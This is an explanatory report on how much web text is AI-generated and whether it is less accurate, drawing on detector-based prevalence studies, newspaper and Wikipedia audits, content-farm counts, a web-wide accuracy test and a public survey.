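# Whether AI-generated web content is less accurate, and how readers and platforms respond to undisclosed AI authorship

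## What counts as AI-generated web text, and how much of it there is

AI-generated web text is text on public web pages written wholly or mainly by a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing how to continue a text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI-generated text has spread through blogs, company pages, encyclopedia articles, news sites and forums, often without readers being told.

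People disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with AI-generated web text. Some think AI-generated pages contain more errors than pages people write, though researchers who have looked for a loss of accuracy across the web as a whole have not measured one. Some readers would object to the text even if every sentence were correct, because they want a person to take responsibility for what they read. Site operators who ban AI text, label it or leave it alone are in effect choosing among these views.

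A typical example is an article that Tasmania Tours, a small Australian tour operator, posted in July 2025 on the best hot springs in Tasmania. It recommended "Weldborough Hot Springs", a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the northeast, but Weldborough has no hot springs. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported that the local river is so cold that prospectors wear wetsuits in it. Tourists came looking for the springs, and the owner of the village hotel was soon taking about five phone calls a day about them. The tour company's owner said that he had outsourced his marketing and normally reviewed each post, but that this one went live while he was out of the country. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, reported that the outside firm used AI and that the article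 listed the invented springs alongside the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs.

### Terms

AI-assisted text is text that a person drafted and a language model edited or partly wrote. The line between it and AI-generated text is blurry, since many writers ask a model for a first draft and then rework it. One collection of English essays and scientific texts, used to test detection software, includes 258 pieces that people wrote together with a model. The model supplied a median of 77% of the text in these pieces, so more than half of them count as AI-generated under the definition above, although a person worked on every one.

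Undisclosed AI authorship means publishing either kind of text without a disclosure, which is a statement or label from the author or the site that AI was used. Failing to disclose is not always meant to deceive. The owner of Tasmania Tours, for example, had not read the article himself.

The Weldborough page also helps separate three faults that complaints about AI text tend to confuse. One is the refuted claim, a factual statement that reliable evidence contradicts, such as "Weldborough has hot springs," which anyone can check by visiting.

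A failed verification is a mismatch between a statement and the source cited for it. For example, an encyclopedia article might give the year a town was founded and cite a real local history that never mentions the year. The year may still be right. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, often sees this problem. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that chatbots readily write encyclopedic sentences with citations, but frequently the cited source does not contain the claim. An earlier Wiki Education post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, notes that an editor cannot tell from the citation whether such a sentence is true.

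Other claims are too vague to check. The Tasmanian article called the springs a "favourite" among hikers without saying which hikers or how many. Even if the springs had existed, nobody could have confirmed or refuted that. Accuracy tests usually leave out such claims, so a page made up of them can pass a fact-check while telling the reader almost nothing.

Language models learn to mimic the patterns and styles of human writing, as Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center. A model builds a sentence piece by piece, choosing at each step something that fits what came before. Well-documented facts usually come out right because the training text repeats them. Where that text is thin, a continuation can be fluent but false. A fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its source is usually called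 a hallucination. For example, a list of the seven best hot springs needs seven entries, each with a place name, a setting and some praise, and a model can write all of that for a place that does not exist. The Tasmanian list also included Liaweenee, described as the coldest place in Australia, so the model may well have had too few real springs to fill the list. Citations go wrong in the same way, because the encyclopedic style requires footnotes even when no suitable source exists.

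Every count below comes from AI detectors, programs that estimate from wording alone whether a machine wrote a text, because web pages carry no record of who or what wrote them. A detector scores a text on word choices and sentence structures common in AI writing, and the researchers decide what score counts as AI. Detectors will wrongly flag some human-written pages, known as false positives, and miss some machine-written ones. The score doesn't measure whether the page is accurate.

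### Four estimates that disagree

Recent estimates of the share of web text that is AI-generated range from 10% to about half, mostly because they count different things. The most important distinction is between the stock, which is everything online on a given date, and the flow, which is what people and companies published in a given period. Much of the stock is older than ChatGPT.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated the share of newly archived web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-assisted text. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled web addresses from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of stored web pages, and took the oldest stored copy of each. They ran the longest paragraph of each copy through Pangram v3, a commercial detector that classifies text as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated,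 excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. In the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35% of newly archived pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. A page can be online for years before the Archive first copies it, so the later samples probably include some older human-written pages, which would lower the figure a little.

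An estimate that covers only articles is higher. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies the public web. Each page had to be an article or a list, with a publication date, at least 100 words and the hidden markup that identifies it as an article. Averaged over three detectors, 49.9% of the articles dated to the first quarter of 2026 were mostly AI-written. The sample excludes shop pages, official forms and forum threads. Graphite attributes the boom to companies that hope for search traffic and use models in place of writers who cost hundreds of dollars an article. The figure of about half therefore applies to the kind of page that companies have the strongest incentive to automate.

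Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, without filtering by age or type. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The two figures would be consistent if about 29% of the pages were newer than ChatGPT, but that assumes the dated pages are typical. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and according to Pew Research Center's methodology they are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues' study also found 35%, but the two samples are a year apart, so the results are less comparable than they appear.

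All these figures are raw counts, or averages of raw counts. The largest of the four studies, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, corrects for detector error. The simplest version of such a correction takes one line. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the fraction of them the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages it wrongly flags, then

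raw share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, and so *p* = (raw share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

To estimate the false-positive rate *f*, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when nearly every flag must be a false alarm. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in those snapshots, and it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated pieces in test collections of English text. With these rates, a raw share of 10% becomes 8% after correction, and a raw share of 25% becomes 30%. Uncorrected counts therefore overstate the amount of AI text when it is rare and understate it when it is common.

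The full model estimates the false-alarm rate separately by language, page length, type of address and the site's place in the web's link network, and it lets the error rates shift once after 2021. Applied to 5.1 million pages in all languages, it estimates that the share with AI-generated or AI-edited text was 23.6% in August 2026. Other reasonable settings gave 22.3% to 24.2%. Without the shift in error rates, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

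| Study | What it counts | Date | Share | Corrected for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, longest paragraph | First half of 2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% | No, but averages three detectors |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
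| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, any language | August 2026 | 23.6% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% | Yes |

The 10% and 32.8% estimates both describe the stock of English pages, within a month of each other, so the difference between stock and flow cannot explain the gap. Part of it comes from what counts as a page. Visokay and colleagues strip out menus and other boilerplate and keep only pages with at least 500 characters left, which removes about two-fifths of what Common Crawl holds. They estimate that without this step the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages. The Pew team's strict detector setting, which flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. The range for English is wide, and the higher figure is the better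 guide to pages with something to read on them.

The studies also differ on the trend. Graphite finds the share flat since early 2025, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took this as a sign that AI content has not overtaken the web. Visokay and colleagues find the stock rising faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. A constant flow can keep raising the stock, but it would not normally make it rise faster. The most likely explanation is that AI text is now spreading through pages Graphite leaves out, such as the ordinary pages of small businesses, though nobody has tested this directly.

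Although four separate teams ran the studies, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all four used a detector from the same company, Pangram. Graphite also used two other detectors. Visokay and colleagues used one other, but it was close to uninformative on real web pages, so their result rests mainly on Pangram's open model. Still, every estimate is far below the forecast in a 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

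### Where the text sits, and how often a reader meets it

AI text is most common on sites that other sites rarely link to. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking in. In the lowest tier, which holds 90% of all sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 11.6% in the highest tier, which has about 900 sites, including those of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two lowest tiers, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant, account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021. The figures barely change after controlling for language, page length and type of web address.

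The share of AI-generated text also varies by domain type and language. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 10% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only around 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669. The corrected estimates are higher for every domain type, at 29.5% for .com and 5.8% for .gov, but the order is the same. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 17.0% for pages with no English, roughly half the share for English-only pages, although that estimate depends heavily on how well detectors work in other languages.

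The share of web pages that contain AI text is a poor guide to how much of it people read. PageRank offers a rough way to estimate reading, since a site's score can represent the time that someone following links at random would spend there. By this measure, the most linked tier of sites has about 4% of pages but 30% of the attention, while the least linked has 38% of pages and 21% of the attention. Weighting the tiers by attention lowers the overall AI share from 23.6% to between 16% and 23%, depending on whether the AI share in the tiers in between is set nearer 13.2% (the figure for the second most linked tier) or 27.5%. The share would be higher for English pages.

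Readers reach pages through search engines, feeds and messages, not by following links at random. Graphite says that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. It suspects that they also draw less traffic, but has not measured that. People also read text that none of these studies cover. Common Crawl does not reach pages behind logins or inside apps, which rules out many of the large social platforms, and the 500-character minimum excludes most single comments and reviews.

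How often people encounter AI text therefore depends a good deal on what they are looking for. Questions about tax rules or a well-known university lead mostly to heavily linked and official sites, where the share is low. Questions about a small town, a local tradesman or an out-of-the-way walk lead to less-linked sites, where the share is higher and few other pages contradict a wrong one. Tasmania Tours was a small operator, but its article about a former mining village persuaded a group of 24 drivers from the mainland to make a detour for the springs.

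## The case that AI-generated pages are less accurate

Those who think AI-generated pages are less accurate argue that language models still make errors in fluent prose. They also argue that publishers use models mainly to save labour, and that much of this labour is the checking that would have caught those errors. If both claims are true, AI-generated pages will be less accurate on average than pages people write, even if a careful editor could have made the same drafts accurate.

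Models do not have to be very unreliable for this to happen. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries that the AI assistants in three web browsers wrote of 13,777 news articles. The researchers had a language model compare each sentence with the original article. By its judgement the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5% and left the other 14.7% open. An error rate of 2.5% per sentence sounds low, but a page has many sentences. If each one has the same independent chance of being wrong, then for a page of *n* sentences

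chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.975ⁿ,

which is 40% for a page of 20 sentences. In practice errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure, while a model with no article in front of it has more room to go wrong. Either way, a publisher who wants clean pages needs someone to check all of them, including the many that turn out to be fine.

Checking AI drafts is expensive because an editor has to trace every name, figure and quotation from scratch, whereas a reporter who writes up a council meeting knows which facts came from notes and which from the agenda. A publisher that checks AI drafts properly therefore saves only the cost of drafting, but it can save much more and publish far more pages if it lets its editors skim. Gizmodo described the result at the technology site CNET, where editors had to sift through piles of AI drafts and could easily miss an error among so many authoritative-sounding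 statements.

The argument that AI-generated pages are less accurate fails if publishers check them thoroughly, or if the people models replaced made just as many mistakes. Testing it requires comparing published AI-generated pages with published human-written ones.

### The audit of American newspapers

The most direct comparison comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June and September 2025. Pangram, the detector behind most estimates of how much web text is AI-generated, classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked machine-written and others human. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, and Bradley Emi, who wrote the detector's technical report with him, are co-authors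 of the paper, so the company has an interest in the result. As a check, the researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through GPTZero, a rival detector, which agreed on 490 of the 500 that Pangram had classified as human and 392 of the 500 that Pangram had classified as AI-generated.

The researchers then fact-checked 200 articles by hand, 100 that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one hallucination, a term they also used for human errors, in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. With samples of 100, the margins of error are wide, roughly 32% to 51% for the AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for the human-written ones, but the two ranges are far from overlapping. The paper does not describe matching the articles by newspaper or topic, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of newspaper that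 uses AI.

Most of the paper's examples of errors are refuted claims. An article in the *LA Sentinel* put the share of adult American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, at 52%. The real figure is 19%. The same article called Donald Trump the former president in 2025, while he was in office. The *Santa Fe Reporter* gave 2030 as the year in which a government programme expires, which is three years too late. *The Advocate-Messenger*, in an article about its own history, claimed to appear in print five days a week, when it appears twice. Anyone at the newspaper could have caught that mistake without looking anything up, which suggests that no one read the draft carefully.

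The *Suncoast News* made a subtler error in its report on a Board of Commissioners meeting, putting words in quotation marks that do not appear in the transcript. Most of the quotations were close paraphrases, but a reader would take them for exact words. Other quotations in AI-flagged articles do seem to be real. Among the flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1% contained one that Pangram judged to be human-written. Much of this journalism probably starts from genuine material that a model then writes up.

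If the two samples are typical, AI-generated articles made up about one-twentieth of the collection but nearly a third of the faulty articles, leaving mixed articles aside. On these figures, humans wrote roughly 8,500 faulty articles in one summer and AI generated roughly 4,000. Humans therefore produced most of the faulty articles, but an AI-generated article was about eight times as likely to contain an error.

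AI use was also more common at smaller newspapers, which are likely to have less editing. Pangram flagged 9.3% of their articles as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000. Many small papers published little or no AI text, while a minority published a great deal. One outlet, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters.

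Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 authors (96.5%) did not disclose any use of AI. They also counted 188 of the 200 publishers (94%) as not disclosing it, based on public policies rather than labels on the articles. Of these, 186 had no policy that the researchers could find and two had one that forbade AI use. The other twelve had a policy that allowed it. The researchers also traced the work of ten reporters, nearly all veterans, chosen because the detector had flagged several of their recent articles. The flagged share of their work rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and none of the ten told readers.

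### Real sources that do not support the text

Anyone with a search engine could have caught most of the newspaper errors, but the main fault found in encyclopedia articles is harder to see. Wiki Education ran the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, which flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT. About half the organisation's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand. Only 7% cited invented sources, fewer than the staff had expected. But more than two-thirds contained claims that did not appear in the sources cited for them, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence had this problem. The review had no matched set of human-written articles, so it does not show how often new editors make the same mistake without a model.

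Invented sources are easy to detect because a search for the title or a click on the link turns up nothing, and software can check every footnote in an article this way. Discovering that a real source does not support a sentence is harder. An editor has to get the book or journal article and read enough of it to be sure the fact is missing, which takes longer than finding a fact that is there, and then do the same for the next sentence. A relevant title also makes editors less likely to check, since a local history is where one would expect to find the year a town was founded. The unsupported sentence may still be true, so keeping it means finding another source, and deleting it may remove a fact.

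Wiki Education's experience fits this account. Most of the text its staff removed had looked acceptable on a quick reading. Cleaning up the articles probably took far longer than contributors had spent creating them, and the organisation concluded that it could have researched and written the articles itself more quickly than it could verify AI drafts. It now screens participants' edits automatically.

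The date of a cited source occasionally shows that it cannot support the claim. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, copied its entry on the Canadian singer Feist from Wikipedia but added that her father had died in May 2021. The cited source was a *Vice* list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, published in 2017, four years before the date given for his death.

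Grokipedia also shows that having many footnotes is no sign of reliability. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), it carries many more citations than Wikipedia, to sources of every quality, including conversations with Grok itself. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares Grokipedia claim by claim with a rival AI-written encyclopedia that the researchers built. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, yet its rate of false claims was more than twice as high. Using Wikipedia as evidence, the researchers could neither confirm nor refute 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims, against 13.3% for their own encyclopedia. AI-written encyclopedias can evidently differ a great deal in accuracy, which depends partly on how the publisher uses the model.

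The problem on Wikipedia extends beyond Wiki Education's students. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors other than Pangram to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subjects or took sides on a controversial topic.

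### Errors in translation

Language models can introduce errors even when they translate an article that already supplies the facts and footnotes. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models, published translations with errors that the originals did not contain. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. A translated article on the French Senate election of 1879 had new paragraphs that cited an unrelated source. A draft on the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but that page does not mention the family. Lebleu checked the articles in the order listed rather than looking for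 bad ones, but the sample was too small to estimate an error rate.

The association's working conditions show how saving on labour can let errors through. A job advertisement offered translators $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator producing 20 articles in 40 hours has two hours for each, and is supposed to compare the text in both languages and check the citations in that time. Other Wikipedia editors said some translators had very poor English and did not read through their work. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that it pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and requires translators to check their text against the cited sources. He acknowledged that errors occur and said some of the worst cases involved unusually high output for the time spent.

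Wikipedia's editors decided that a translator who receives four warnings about failed verification within six months will face a block at the next offence, but they did not ban the translations. The association now also has another model compare the finished draft with the original.

### Two early cases

The first well-known example came from CNET. In January 2023, after the news site Futurism revealed that CNET was quietly publishing AI-written articles, CNET's editors audited all 77 of them. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 needed corrections. The editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that only a small number needed substantial ones. Others had minor faults, such as incomplete company names or vague wording. CNET did not publish a similar audit of its human-written articles, so there is no baseline for the 53% correction rate. Thorbecke,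 in *Plagued with errors*, reported that the site then paused the tool. The newspaper audit suggests that the practice spread anyway, usually without disclosure.

Programming questions allow a stricter test because an expert can usually tell whether an answer is right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, and found errors in 52%. In about half of the wrong answers, the model had misunderstood the question. Others described functions that do not exist or included code that did not work. ChatGPT did worse on obscure questions: 58% of its answers to the least viewed questions contained errors, compared with 45% for the most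 viewed. The invented hot springs in Tasmania fit this pattern.

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones, without saying which were which. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That 77% partly reflects the choice of questions, since ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Most of the programmers said wrong answers had convinced them because the explanations were thorough and readable.

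Models have improved so much at programming since GPT-3.5 that the 52% figure no longer reflects current ones. Results were mixed even then. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites an earlier comparison on privacy questions from the same site, in which 74% of human answers and 71% of ChatGPT's were accurate. The finding that polished explanations made programmers less wary is more likely to apply to newer models, which write even better explanations, but it comes from only twelve people.

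### Content farms, books and health pages

Some sites publish AI-generated articles without checking them. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells its data to advertisers, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026 and was finding another 300 to 500 a month. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) had earlier reported 1,121 AI-generated sites. These sites have bland names such as *Times Business News*, publish dozens of articles a day and earn most of their money from automated advertising. One of them, *News 24*, falsely reported in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the rapper Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The article carried advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands, so the publisher lost no money from the error and may have made some.

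The count of AI content farms does not measure accuracy. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, lists four criteria for a content farm: substantial AI content, no significant human oversight, an appearance that suggests human journalists, and no disclosure. A site could meet all four and still publish only accurate articles. Some of the false articles are also deliberate. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation in which people chose the false claims and AI only made them cheaper to spread. Totals also depend heavily on the definition used and on how thoroughly someone searches. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, describes a count of more than 15,000 such sites in French alone.

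AI-written books raise the same concern, but with less evidence. Mollman (2023) reported that the New York Mycological Society had warned about AI-written mushroom-foraging guides, in which a single error can be fatal. Similar books were still on sale two years later, and sellers withdrew some only after press coverage. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found 517 children's non-fiction books on Amazon that appeared to be wholly or partly AI-generated, with glaring errors on their front covers. *AI Studies*, a page from the AI-detection company Originality.ai, warns that AI-written books on herbal remedies are dangerous. But the company measured only how likely the books were to be AI-written, and inferred the danger from that.

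Health text is the one area where the comparison has gone both ways. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, ten AI tools and four surgeons in training each wrote a short article on liver surgery. PubMed, the main index of medical research, listed all of the references in the human articles but only 46% of those in the AI articles. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* compared existing websites on type 2 diabetes with AI-generated text. Human raters judged both to be only fair and found no significant difference in quality. They scored overall quality rather than checking each claim, so a few serious errors might not have affected the scores.

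### What lists of incidents can show

Much of the public case against AI text consists of lists of failures. Tobitt (2026) keeps one, *AI journalism mistakes*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. It includes a quotation in *The New York Times* attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI summary of his views. Such lists prove that a kind of error happens, and they often show how it got past an editor. The *Mississippi Free Press* became suspicious of a column by a fake author only when the invoice arrived under a different name.

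Lists of known failures can't give an error rate, because they don't count the AI-generated pages that had nothing wrong with them. They also miss most failures: the newspaper audit implies thousands of faulty AI-generated articles in three months, and almost none of those will ever appear on a list. Some entries aren't about factual errors at all. The Australian site *Crikey*, for example, withdrew a series of articles because a writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for editing.

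Larger collections have the same limits. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and represents each by a single media article, so it misses incidents that no journalist covered. Fact-checkers choose their cases too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what it checks. That is a share of the claims Full Fact selected, so it doesn't show how much AI-generated content is false. AI's involvement is also often uncertain. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 Full Fact articles with a possible AI element, and only 33 of them give an unequivocal verdict that AI played a role.

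The databases can also suggest causes that nobody has established. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs one of the three that Popchanovska and colleagues used. Its entry on CNET, *CNET Lays Off Staff After AI-Generated Articles Cause Errors and Plagiarism Scandal* (2023), mentions the loss of about 10% of the staff directly after the faulty articles, as if the articles had led to the layoffs, but gives no evidence that they did. The summary ends with a note that it is AI-generated.

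## The case that AI text has not made the web less accurate

AI-generated newspaper articles can contain errors far more often than human ones without the web as a whole having become less accurate. Suppose that a fraction *a* of web pages is AI-generated, that these pages have error rate *m*, and that people writing the same pages would have had error rate *h*. Then

change in the web's error rate = *a* × (*m* − *h*).

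Those who doubt that AI has made the web less accurate mostly argue that *m* and *h* are close. They say people already made plenty of mistakes, and models are often as reliable as the writers they replace. They also think the public is more alarmed than the measurements justify.

Newspapers may understate *h*, because reporters usually have editors. Human writers did much worse on Stack Overflow, where about a quarter of the human answers to privacy questions were inaccurate. Much AI text replaces the work of people who are neither reporters nor programmers. Graphite attributes the boom in AI articles to companies that want search traffic and used to pay writers for it. A freelancer compiling a list of hot springs from other websites would probably not have invented one, but might well have copied a wrong price or recommended a pool that had closed. The newspaper and encyclopedia audits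 don't measure *h* for that kind of writing, where AI has replaced the most people.

Jonas Dolezal, who worked on the only accuracy test of the web as a whole, suggested in The Star's *Artificial Internet* (2026) that the internet perhaps "wasn't a particularly truth-adhering place to begin with". His test could have helped settle this, but the paper plots the monthly error rates without stating an average.

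### The web-wide test

Dolezal and colleagues call the idea that AI text is making the web less accurate the "truth decay" hypothesis. They tested it on the archived pages behind their 35% estimate, which came from 33 monthly samples. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any site, so that large sites would not dominate.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find claims worth checking. They gave it up to 6,000 characters of a page's text and asked for up to five specific claims, such as statistics, dates and statements about named people or places, leaving out opinions, predictions and vague claims. On the Tasmania Tours page, the statement that Weldborough has hot springs would have qualified, but not the statement that hikers love them.

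The researchers then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of them the claims from five pages to check. They asked each person to search for at least one or two minutes per claim, to prefer established news, government and academic sites, and to mark the claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. Sessions averaged 41 minutes, or about 100 seconds a claim for someone with the full 25. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped so that the researchers could measure how often annotators agreed, but they do not report the result.

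The error rate for each month was the number of refuted claims divided by the number of claims checked. The researchers compared it with the month's AI score, which combines the detector's estimates of AI-generated and AI-assisted text. If *xₜ* is the AI score in month *t*, *yₜ* is the error rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are their averages over all months, the correlation is

ρ = Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)(*yₜ* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*xₜ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yₜ* − *ȳ*)²].

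The correlation between AI text and refuted claims can run from −1 to 1, and truth decay would make it positive. It was −0.19, so months with more AI text tended to have slightly fewer refuted claims. The p-value was 0.27, which means that if the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 27% of the time. The researchers had set the usual threshold of 5%, so they treated the result as no evidence of a link in either direction.

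The test found no sign that errors rose, but it could easily have missed a rise. Fifty people with five pages each covered at most about 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. The AI share rose through most of the period, and the test in effect checked whether the web's error rate rose too. It did not compare AI pages with human ones, so anything else that changed between 2022 and 2025 could have hidden an effect of AI or been mistaken for one.

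The study counted only refuted claims as errors, so it could miss the fabrications that models are known for. An annotator who looks up a hot spring that does not exist may find no reliable page that denies it, and would then reasonably choose "not enough evidence". The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* also criticizes the use of a model to decide which statements are checkable, because vague or suggestive ones then never reach a human. Dolezal accepts that AI may be adding claims nobody can check, and says the team looked only for verifiably untrue ones.

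Some accounts of the result claim more than the data support. The Star reported that the fact-checkers had found the information "was not wrong", although they had refuted some claims and the study tested only whether the proportion of such claims was rising. Dolezal and colleagues wrote that factual accuracy "may not be a concern in online discourse at present", which is also too strong for a sample of this size. The result does count against the more dramatic predictions, because if AI text had made errors several times as common, even 250 pages would probably have shown some upward trend.

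### What the public believes

Dolezal and colleagues also surveyed 853 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. About 300 of them rated the statement that, as AI content spreads, "I am encountering factually incorrect information and hallucinations more frequently". The paper gives 75.1% as leaning towards agreement, 14.3% as neutral and 20.6% as leaning towards disagreement. These figures add up to 110%, both in the published paper and in the copy on the project's site, so at least one is wrong. Lowering any one of them by ten points would fix the total, which suggests a mistyped digit. The true share who agreed may therefore be 65.1%, still a clear majority.

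The researchers asked the public about five other common beliefs about AI text and tested each against the archived pages. In this table, only the row on factual errors measures accuracy. The others measure similarity, tone, linking, repetition or style.

| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | Adults who agreed | What the researchers measured | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors are more frequent | 75.1% (as printed) | Share of checked claims that were refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
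| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text is longer but says less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

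A majority agreed with each statement, and agreement was no higher for the two that the data supported. The most popular belief, about writing styles, had no significant support. This is what one would expect if many people dislike AI text in general and agree with whatever complaint they are asked about. It does not show that they are wrong about errors, because the accuracy test was by far the smallest of the six. The result on links is also weak reassurance about sourcing. The main fault Wiki Education found was that linked pages did not support the text, and counting links does not detect this.

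Infrequent AI users were more pessimistic than regular users. Among those who took a side, 88.3% of infrequent users' answers agreed with the negative statements, compared with 76.2% of regular users' answers. The gap was wider between people with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (91.3%) and everyone else (71.1%). Both comparisons pool all six beliefs, so neither gives the split on accuracy alone.

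The alarm may come disproportionately from people with little experience of the technology. But some people may avoid AI because they have noticed bad AI text. Regular users might also notice fewer errors, or mind them less.

The survey statement was also about what people encounter, while the test sampled pages from an archive in a way meant to keep popular sites from dominating. If search engines or social media feeds show people more of the inaccurate pages, respondents' impression could be right even though the average page is no less accurate.

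### Models that work from a source

AI text gets its best results on tasks where the model is given a reliable document, such as summarising news. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, the study of browser assistants described above, the original article supported 82.8% of summary sentences on average, though the share varied by browser.

| Browser | Supported by the article | Contradicted | Neither |
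|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% |
| Perplexity Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Google Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% |

The researchers drew the articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right, and collected the summaries in February and March 2026. Accuracy was about the same whatever the outlet's politics, and it varied little by topic, from 80.7% for stories about guns to 85.7% for stories about the courts. The researchers used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to judge accuracy, and agreed with its judgements on 94% of the 880 sentences they checked by hand.

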